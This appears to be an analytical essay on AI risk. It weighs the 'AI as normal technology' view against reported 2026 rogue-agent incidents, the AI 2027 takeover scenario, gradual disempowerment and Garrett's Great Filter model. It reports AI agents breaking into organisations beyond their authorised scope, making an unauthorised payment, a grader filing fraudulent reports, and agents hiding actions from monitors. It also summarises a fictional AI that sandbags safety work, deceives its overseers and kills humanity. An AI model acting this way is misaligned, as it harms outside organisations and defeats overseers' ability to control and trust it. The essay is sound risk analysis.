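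A better model can appear suddenly, but the later stages cannot speed up as quickly. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The essay describes a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported high accuracy, but when researchers tested the tool in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of cases.

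Slow diffusion alone could only delay a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also distinguish capability, which is what a system is able to do, from power, which is roughly the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have almost the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but vastly more power because of their knowledge and tools. AI would add to that power. An AI system would gain power of its own only if people gave it access to money, machines or decisions, and they would have little reason to do so before it had proved reliable on less important tasks. They could also restrict its access, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other hazardous machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI.

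A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *ai is not normal technology*, agrees that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies. The reasoning is sound, since a slow start is compatible with almost any outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion depends less on how fast AI spreads than on whether people decide how much power it gets.

### Slow adoption, fast capability

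The data on adoption mostly support them. Their essay cited an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The economists behind that survey, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, found that about 55% of adults were using it by August 2025. Its share of work hours was 5.7%, up from 4.1% the previous November. Use is growing rapidly from a low base, but most work is still done without it. Investors seem to expect much more adoption. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, the largest such sale on record, but a share price is only a forecast of adoption.

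AI's capabilities have advanced faster. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that well-specified tasks are the easiest to automate and that most jobs also include many poorly specified ones.

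They have also warned against reading too much into a single event. Interest in their essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they called this strange because one product update should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. The same caution applies to one impressive model or one bad summer. But the events of 2026 matter more than a single product update because they involved several companies and bear directly on the claim about power.

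### Agents outside their authorised scope

The table lists the main disclosures. The first four rows follow a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The fifth comes from Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), and the last from Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

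| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer | What the agents did | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face, an AI company | Hugging Face had detected an intrusion a week earlier |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| 5 August | Meta | Broke into a company during a security test | Meta disclosed it and blamed a faulty test set-up |
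| 18 September | Google | Broke into three companies in May | Google disclosed it after the *Wall Street Journal* asked |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Exceeded their instructions on US government websites | OpenAI was reviewing its agents' activity over the summer |
| Mid-October | OpenAI | Caused four more incidents in June, including a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not provided | OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September |

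The known damage was limited. The Securities and Exchange Commission said that agents had not accessed any non-public information, and the Department of Education found no effect on its website or databases. In one of the two October cases that OpenAI rated "critical", a model got past a government website's restrictions and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission. It continued even though its written reasoning repeatedly included the question of whether this was ethical.

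Estimates of the scale vary because they count different things. By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents dating from January to 6 October. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Manifold Security, which sells protection against such incidents, counted 59 public cases across the industry between July 2025 and September 2026 (IT Brew, *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives a far larger number, but it covers problematic behaviour of any kind and is a poor guide to how many cases were serious.

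The incidents may have been a very small share of what the agents did. Anthropic found three breached organisations in 141,000 runs, or one for every 47,000. But developers run agents in enormous numbers, and at the same rate a million runs would lead to breaches at about twenty organisations. A failure rate that would be excellent for a person can therefore be too high for a system that works at this scale.

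Part of the cause may be how developers train the models. During reinforcement learning, another AI model often grades the agent's work, and behaviour that earns a good grade becomes more common. In the hospital case, the automated grader accepted some of the responses and rejected others. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks earlier training had rewarded successful cheating in the same way, because a scoring program that misses a cheat still rewards the work. In the incident of 6 October, a grader itself tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation. The kind of checking that keeps airliners under control gets weaker if the checkers are AI models with the same faults as the systems they check.

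### Pauses in training and release

Developers responded by stopping some of their own work. In August, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic then temporarily halted some reinforcement learning. In September, OpenAI paused again after a research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. The company also called off the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers worried about unauthorised behaviour.

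The second pause lasted 11 days. Before resuming on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments, and they succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws, blocked access to the live internet during training and extended its monitoring. It said that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported. That claim does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit.

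Outside reviewers found further problems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones, and it has held back the general release of some advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced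 AI models to improve safety*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers have moved to safety and security work and more than 100 other employees are following them, though smaller-scale research continues. OpenAI's leaders replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

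The essay *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, and it released updated models in September and November while calling for a slowdown. The essay still treats the delay as real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume.

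The pauses show that people can still stop. Companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars halted valuable work, and none reported an agent it could not shut down. It is less clear how long they can keep doing this. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that pauses therefore loses more ground if its competitors keep going. He wants legislation for this reason, and he also considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable".

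### Detection after the event

People found these episodes and ended them, but usually long after the agents had acted. In Manifold's 59 cases, the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. Some of that delay is reasonable, since a company has to investigate and fix a weakness before disclosing it. But OpenAI did not know about several of its cases for months, and Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

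A delay like this means the public record is always incomplete. OpenAI's 19 incidents occurred over about nine months, or roughly two a month. If incidents continued at that rate and each took 70 days to become public, about five would be undisclosed at any given time. The true number could be much higher, because an agent that hid its actions well might never appear in the record.

These cases give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The remedies were restricted access, better monitoring and the ability to stop a run, all of which they recommend. Some of the failures began with ordinary mistakes in setting up a test. Developers also found it too risky to release a model that did not stay within its limits, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to treat an unreliable tool.

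The evidence fits their account of power less well. They expected AI systems to gain access gradually, after proving themselves on less important tasks, but these agents used access that nobody had meant to give them. Many of the incidents happened during training or testing, before the model became a product. Slow adoption offers little protection against such incidents, because a hospital that takes ten years to adopt an AI system can still lose data to one it never bought.

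People could still correct what had gone wrong, and human control over the wider environment did not fall, so the incidents are not a reversal. But they show that developers could not reliably keep their most capable systems to their assigned tasks. Finding out after 70 days is good enough when an agent has copied hospital statistics, but it would be far too late if the agent had helped someone make a biological weapon or, as in forecasts of an AI takeover, had used the time to make itself impossible to switch off.

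## Two accounts of how humans would lose control: AI 2027 and gradual disempowerment

A tractor does the work of many horses, but a farmer still has to decide which field to plough. An AI system could choose the field, drive the tractor and sell the crop. Because AI can make decisions, it can replace the person who uses a tool as well as the tool itself. Two detailed accounts of how people might lose control start from this difference. In "AI 2027", AI systems take power by deceiving the people who built them. In "Gradual Disempowerment", people hand over one job after another until institutions no longer need them, without anyone seizing power.

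People have worried about losing control to machines since the early years of computing. In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, suggested a mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that was better than people at all such work could design a better machine, which could then do the same. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". AI 2027 describes what might happen if the machine is not docile, while gradual disempowerment is an account of how humans could lose control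 even if it is.

### The race ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues (2025), tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The story splits into alternative endings in October 2027. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors wrote the "race" ending first because they found it the most plausible. They regarded 2027 as the single most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

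AI 2027 begins with OpenBrain using AI to speed up its own research. A speed-up of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on better algorithms in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Writes code well under close management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Runs experiments almost as well as top experts | 3 |
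| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Does any coding task better than the best human | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Leaves most human researchers with nothing useful to add | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | 50 |

Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so making research 10 times as fast makes overall progress about five times as fast. By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. The copies have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments, which keeps them from speeding up research even more. Chinese spies have stolen Agent-2, and DeepCent is only two months behind.

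The trouble comes from OpenBrain's training, which rewards its models mostly for succeeding at difficult tasks and only a little for honesty. Graders can check the facts in only a few areas, and elsewhere they reward a claim that looks honest as much as one that is. Agent-3 therefore learns to do what looks good to its overseers. After much more of this training, Agent-4 wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects. OpenBrain's staff cannot read its reasoning, because the models have reasoned in long lists of numbers instead of English since March. When OpenBrain asks Agent-4 to design its successor, it designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4.

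Researchers catch Agent-4 before it finishes. They find that adding random noise to it improves its performance on some safety research, which suggests it was deliberately doing that work badly. Someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3, but all the evidence is circumstantial, and a pause might give China the lead. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

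After this, people give the AIs almost everything they need. Agent-5 is extremely useful, and by the end of 2027 it is advising senior politicians and generals. It warns the American military about terrifying Chinese weapons, while DeepCent's AI warns Beijing about American ones. Both countries let AI run special industrial zones, which by the end of 2028 are making a million robots a month. In 2029, the two AIs negotiate a peace treaty under which a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 is a compromise between the two AIs' goals, though the public believes it will serve both nations.

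For a while, most diseases have cures and everyone has a luxurious income. But by 2030 the robot economy is running out of space. Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, then triggers the weapons all at once. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. The machines then spread through the solar system and turn trillions of tonnes of planetary material into satellites around the Sun. In the short summary of *AI 2027*, they also send out self-copying probes to colonise space.

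This would reverse the growth of human control but would not be a Great Filter, because the machines would keep expanding. Whether hostile machines would in fact expand matters a great deal for explaining why we see no signs of other civilizations. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the last realistic chance for people to keep control in December 2027, more than two years before the killing starts. In between, people are richer and healthier than ever, so they could not have inferred from good living conditions that they were still in charge.

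In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, returns to models that reason in readable English, and eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. Humans keep control, but only a few company leaders and officials hold it.

### How the forecast has fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 by the group behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, estimated that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix faults in real software, had risen only from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario had predicted 85%. If progress continued at 65% of the forecast pace, the leap from automated coding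 to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group predicted a later range, mid-2028 to mid-2030, because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

By November the group thought events were ahead of the scenario. METR's study of Anthropic had just found that the company had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this was five months ahead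 of the scenario. They now expect an AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

There are good reasons to treat this with caution. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR also thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a fully automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

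The forecasts have moved a lot. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Then, in November, Lifland's median for the automated researcher fell from about 2030 to 2027, and the METR report was the largest single reason. A forecast that can shift by three years largely because of one report should not be treated as precise.

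Sceptics have made predictions too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* calls *AI 2027* "way off" and predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027. METR's findings already count against that prediction, although human researchers still direct the work at Anthropic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about how closely those scores track progress towards human-level AI, a disagreement that better scores would not settle.

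The grades also provide very little evidence about the part of the story where humans lose control. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that forecasters can score benchmarks and revenue, but nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues could be right about the speed of progress but wrong about the goals AI systems would have.

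### The case for a takeover and its weak points

A takeover could happen without OpenBrain, the stolen model or the false treaty. The general argument has four steps:

1. Companies build AI systems that are better than people at strategy, persuasion, hacking and engineering.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
3. Power and freedom from being switched off help with almost any large goal, so these systems have a reason to resist human control.
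4. By the time they resist, people have given them enough access to win.

If each step had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of a takeover would be about 41%. At 50% a step, it would be about 6%. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore disagree widely about the result. Any single detailed story of a takeover is less likely still. Lifland accepted this on the podcast AXRP (*50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026), but thought a specific story was useful because vague claims are hard to test.

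Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, is near the upper end of this range. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He says this is a subjective opinion, since there is no model or set of similar past events from which to calculate it. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military.

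Christiano's evidence is mainly about the second step. He argues that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that punishing them sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 behaved almost as they would have in an attempted takeover, except that they did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

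Those two things are a large part of what the argument has to establish. An agent that breaks into a server to improve its score may have no further use for power once the test is over. In *AI 2027*, training gradually turns the AI's useful habits, such as acquiring resources and knowledge, into goals in themselves. This is possible, but nobody has shown that it would happen, and Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus in the literature on what goals such systems would have. They also say that their story would be much more optimistic if the models were still reasoning mostly in honest English, because people could notice bad intentions far more easily. In the hospital-data case of 2026, the model still left written reasoning that people could read.

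The fourth step depends on people continuing despite warnings. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's committee kept using a model that seemed to be sabotaging its work. Real events have been more encouraging, since OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training in 2026 after incidents that did limited damage, though only for weeks. But AI 2027 imagined the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the real lead among American companies was only zero to two months according to the February grading, so the leader has less time for caution before its rivals catch up.

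It is also unclear why the machines would kill everyone. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so machines with collectors all around the Sun could leave us our share and lose almost no energy. The scenario partly explains the killing, which happens before the machines have spread into space, when they still want the land. People might also build a rival AI if left alone. Even so, an AI with a slight concern for humans might spare them.

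This is a serious objection to the prediction that humans would go extinct, but not to the prediction that they would lose control. Any humans the machines spared would live on terms the machines chose. Christiano similarly argues that a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control even if no AI system plots against them. Economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they could not function without human participation, it argues. People can vote, strike or take their business elsewhere, and institutions usually have to respond. If AI did most human work more cheaply, institutions could ignore people much more easily.

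Companies need workers, who spend their wages as customers. If machines do the work, companies can increasingly trade among themselves. A mining company could sell copper to a chip factory, which sells chips to a data centre, which sells geological analysis back to the mining company. None of these companies would have to employ people or sell to them. People might still become richer while their share of the economy shrank. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out a worse case as a chain of events in which machines displace people from paid work until they cannot afford what they need to survive.

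Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. A coup in Moscow failed in August 1991 partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. An army of obedient machines would remove that check. Governments would also have less reason to educate people or keep them healthy if the economy did not need their work.

Culture has also depended on people, though less obviously. Ideas have needed human minds to carry them, so a belief that quickly ruined everyone who held it usually would not spread far. AI systems can now write stories, recommend them and respond to one another's work. As they do more of this, ideas could spread because AI systems tend to produce and recommend them, or because they hold people's attention, even if those ideas make people's lives worse.

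The figures in this example of a changing state are invented:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from workers' wages | 80 | 20 |
| Tax from AI firms | 5 | 170 |
| Other revenue | 15 | 10 |
| **Total revenue** | **100** | **200** |
| Share lost if workers strike | 80% | 10% |
| Share lost if AI firms leave | 5% | 85% |

The government has twice as much money, so it could give every citizen a generous income. But suppose the AI firms want to build data centres on farmland and most voters object. Before, the government could side with the voters at little risk to its revenue. Now it would risk 85% of its revenue by doing so, while a general strike would cost it only 10%. The voters have much less bargaining power, even though the law has not changed and everyone still has a vote.

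Something like this already happens in countries that depend on oil revenue. Many of them are autocracies whose rulers depend little on taxing their citizens. Norway is an important exception, because it was a strong democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, police its streets and do most of its other work. Oil revenue replaced only some of the taxes they paid, whereas AI could also replace their work.

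Losses in one area would make losses in the others more likely. As wages fell, AI firms would have more money for lobbying and trade unions would have less, so governments might pass laws that speed up automation. AI-written news and entertainment could persuade people that the change was natural. Many people would turn to the state for an income just when the state had less need of them.

### Could people keep their influence without being needed?

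If AI systems are obedient, their owners could ask them to protect human interests. A loyal AI could warn its owner that a new law would reduce people's influence, and help organise against it. This is a good objection, because people often lose political fights because they lack time and information, and AI could provide both.

But AI systems that obey their individual owners may not be enough to keep humans in control. Such systems could help each owner get ahead of the others and together produce a result that hardly any owner wanted, as happened with fossil fuels and the climate. They could also help the owners reach an agreement that would benefit them all, but agreements need enforcement, which would be easier to set up while people still had the power to insist on it. People who owned little would also have fewer or weaker AI systems to defend them.

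If everyone held shares in AI firms, falling wages would matter much less, and people might stay powerful as owners. But their share of capital could still shrink, because people spend some of what they earn. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that people own 90% of all capital and AI-run funds own the other 10%. Both earn 10% a year on their capital. People spend half of this, so their capital grows by 5% a year, while the funds reinvest everything. People's share of the total falls to about 69% after 30 years and about 36% after 60, even though they are by then nearly nineteen times as rich as when they began.

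A government could stop this by taxing the funds or by passing a law that requires every fund to have human owners who receive the profits. People could therefore use their votes to protect their capital, which could in turn help to protect their votes. But if AI firms gained enough political influence to weaken the law, people's share of the economy would fall, making it harder for them to change the law back.

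Competition could also put anyone who kept people in charge at a disadvantage. A bank that waits for a person to approve each loan will lose customers to one that lends in seconds, and an army that waits for human orders may lose battles. This effect is easy to exaggerate, since rich countries have prospered while banning child labour and limiting working hours, even though some of their competitors do neither. But those rules are a relatively small disadvantage, whereas keeping humans in charge would be a very large one if machines made better decisions thousands of times faster. The law can require everyone in a country to keep humans in charge, but rival countries would need a treaty and a way for each side to check that the other was complying.

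Accounts of gradual disempowerment also tend to assume that AI will keep advancing while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in its critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. The assumption is questionable because data centres need electricity, investors and political permission, and millions of people who had lost their incomes could threaten all three. Serious unrest might stop the process early, but it could also make a frightened government rely more on AI for policing, so it would not necessarily help people regain control.

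There is little evidence of gradual disempowerment so far. People still do most work without AI, and governments depend overwhelmingly on human workers. But Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguard, giving AI more power only as it proves reliable, would not prevent gradual disempowerment, since in this account people hand over so much power because AI is reliable.

### Noticing the loss and undoing it

Only AI 2027 depends on AI being misaligned. If OpenBrain had known how to give its models the goals it intended, Agent-4 would not have sabotaged its safety research, and the danger would have been that a few people used an obedient superintelligence to rule everyone else. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI systems always followed instructions. Better alignment would therefore help much more against an AI takeover than against gradual disempowerment. Preventing gradual disempowerment would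 also require decisions about taxes, ownership and which jobs to reserve for people.

The two accounts also differ in how easily people could notice that they were losing control. In *AI 2027*, researchers find warning signs about three months before control is lost, but an intelligent AI is working against them and trying to hide the rest. A typical rogue-agent incident in 2026 took 70 days to become public, which would have been most of that time. In a gradual loss, nobody needs to hide anything, so statisticians could track the share of income that goes to workers, the sources of government revenue and the number of decisions that people still review.

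It is hard to know when to act against a gradual loss of control, because no single month looks much worse than the one before. The term itself is also unclear. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, complained that some people use "losing control" to mean extinction and others to mean something as mild as gradual disempowerment. A more useful test is whether people could reverse an important decision about AI if most of them wanted to, and what they would have to give up to do it. Governments could test this on a small scale by running a tax office or a power grid without AI for a week.

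A takeover that kills everyone cannot be undone. Even in the race ending, though, Agent-5 avoids an open coup in December 2027 because people could probably still switch it off. A gradual loss would be fairly easy to reverse at first, since parliaments could tax AI firms and require human officials, but it would become harder as people lost bargaining power and skills. If hardly anyone had trained as an engineer or a doctor for thirty years, a country that switched off its AI systems might be unable to run its own hospitals. Its people might live comfortably for a very long time, but they would have to keep the machines running even if they disliked what the machines did. An economy that had stopped serving people could grow whether its machines settled other planets or never left the Earth.

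## Garrett's model: AI ends civilisations within 200 years

The astronomer Michael Garrett's paper *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (*Acta Astronautica*, 2024) tries to explain why we have found no signs of alien civilisations. He argues that AI tends to destroy a civilisation while it still lives on a single planet, so technical civilisations typically last only 100 to 200 years.

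### AI before settlement

Garrett assumes that other technical civilisations arise in our Galaxy and that all of them develop AI early on, followed by superintelligence. AI research mostly needs data and computing power, and AI systems can help improve themselves. Settling another planet is slower because it also takes energy, new materials, and ways to keep people healthy and governed far from home. Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or even centuries. A species that develops superintelligence first will face it while its whole population is still on one planet.

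The disaster could be a war between rival groups, which would give AI a role in their weapons before it became superintelligent because faster decisions are an advantage in battle. Each side's systems would react to the other's too quickly for anyone to intervene, and a small clash could become a nuclear war that nobody intended. Garrett added in an article for The Conversation that such a war could also destroy the AI systems.

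Alternatively, a superintelligence could kill its makers, for example by releasing a highly infectious and deadly virus. Garrett finds it hard to imagine that it would need them, and suggests it might see them as a nuisance because they use so much energy and space. He doubts that people could save themselves by linking their brains to computers, because bodies need constant upkeep and brains process information slowly.

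Garrett thinks a species living on several planets would be much safer. If AI destroyed one settlement, the others could learn from what went wrong. Remote outposts could also serve as test sites for advanced AI.

This order of events is plausible for humanity, but it is harder to believe that nearly every civilisation follows it. A species on a planet with weak gravity and a habitable neighbour might settle that neighbour before building fast computers, and a late filter would have to stop that species too.

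### The Drake equation

To compare his scenario with the silent sky, Garrett used an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake wrote in 1961. It estimates N, the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that are sending out radio signals at any one time:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × ft × L

| Term | Meaning | Garrett's value |
|---|---|---|
| R | Stars that form in the Galaxy each year | |
| fp | Fraction of stars with planets | |
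| ne | Suitable planets in each of those systems, on average | R × fp × ne = 0.1 |
| fl | Fraction of suitable planets where life develops | |
| fi | Fraction of those where intelligence develops | |
| ft | Fraction of those where a technical civilisation develops | fl × fi × ft = 0.1 |
| L | Years for which a civilisation sends radio signals, on average | 100 to 200 |

The equation estimates the number of civilisations by multiplying the rate at which they appear by how long they last. In the same way, a university that admits 1,000 students a year to a three-year course has about 3,000 students at any time.

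The value of 0.1 for the astronomical terms comes from *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* (Prantzos, 2020). Prantzos estimated that the Galaxy has formed about eight stars a year on average, that about 10% of them have a suitable mass, and that about 20% of those have a roughly Earth-sized planet at a suitable distance. This gives 0.16 habitable planets a year, which he rounded to 0.1. He considered the estimate rather optimistic, but it is far more certain than any of the next three terms.

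For those terms Garrett used a combined value of 0.1. He acknowledged that this was highly optimistic and that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. The equation then becomes

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

If L is 100 years, there is one civilisation in the Galaxy at a time, and if L is 200 years, there are two. We might be one of them, so it would not be surprising that we have not heard from anyone.

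The result changes completely if the biological and social terms together come to one in a million, which is the lowest value that Prantzos plotted:

| Biological and social terms | N if L is 200 years | N if L is 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 0.1 |

Prantzos interprets an N below 1 as the fraction of time during which the Galaxy contains a civilisation, so it is compatible with our existence. If N is 0.1, the Galaxy contains a civilisation for a tenth of its history. Civilisations could then last a million years each, without any AI disaster, and most would still hear from no others. We can't rule this out, because we don't know how rare life is.

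Garrett's optimism about biology also means that his filter must stop almost every civilisation from expanding. Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, point out that the number of signals detectable today is the total number there have ever been, multiplied by L and divided by the age of the Galaxy (about 10 billion years). If two civilisations exist now and each lasts 200 years, there must have been about 100 million in all. If only a tenth of them arose early enough to have reached us, an even chance that none of those 10 million expanded requires each one's chance of expanding to be about 7 in 100 million. With the one-in-a-million value, only about 100 civilisations would have had time to reach us, and each could have a 0.7% chance of expanding. Most of them would still have to fail or stay at home, but the filter could be much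 less strict.

### Where the 200 years come from

Garrett's value for L is not based on any observation. In The Conversation, he reached a figure of less than 100 years by counting from 1960, when people became able to exchange signals between the stars, to 2040, his estimate for the arrival of superintelligence. This assumes that civilisation ends when superintelligence arrives, which is the point in dispute. A reader raised this objection in the comments on Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024). The calculation shows that Garrett's scenario is compatible with a silent Galaxy, but it gives no reason to think that the scenario is true.

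Garrett also uses a typical lifespan where his equation requires an average, which a few exceptions can change enormously. Suppose that one in every 1,000 civilisations lasts 10 million years and the rest last 200. The average is then about 10,200 years, and the equation gives about 100 civilisations at a time instead of two. His result therefore depends on there being almost no long-lived exceptions.

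Balbi and Ćirković tested how much exceptions matter by simulating a million technosignatures (observable traces of technology) within 1,000 light years of Earth. They made every order of magnitude of duration equally likely, up to a billion years. The traces detectable from Earth today were overwhelmingly long-lived. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) adds that humanity's lifespan is a poor guide, since other societies may vary widely and a few very old ones could dominate the average.

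### What the searches can tell us

Garrett says his result is consistent with the failure of radio searches to find other civilisations, but much longer lifespans are consistent with it too. One search he cites covered 11,680 of the Galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars. If civilisations lasted 10,000 years, his equation would give 100 of them in the Galaxy, and the chance that the search covered even one would be about 1 in 86,000. If they lasted a million years, the chance would be about 1 in 860. Radio telescopes can also pick up powerful signals from more distant stars behind their targets, so the true chances are somewhat higher, but astronomers should still have expected to find nothing even if civilisations lasted a million years.

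Distance also makes detection harder. Prantzos calculated that even 100,000 civilisations would typically be several hundred light years apart. Garrett says that present telescopes cover too little of the sky at once to have much chance of finding a handful of civilisations, and he recommends instruments that could observe nearly all of it.

His later work shows that the failed searches tell us little about the fate of civilisations. *Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett, 2025) repeats the calculation and again finds one or two civilisations, but replaces L with the time for which we could detect a civilisation's technology. A civilisation becomes detectable when its signals are strong enough to cross interstellar space, and stops being detectable when it adopts technology that our instruments cannot pick up. If technology improves a millionfold in between, which takes about 20 doublings, this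 detectable period lasts about 100 years at five years per doubling. *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) puts the period at less than about 20 years for machine civilisations that double their technology every year or faster.

On this account, advanced civilisations may be common and long-lived, and Garrett says the silence need not point to self-destruction. The same search results and nearly the same equation are therefore consistent with both a Galaxy where AI kills everyone and one where AI civilisations flourish undetected.

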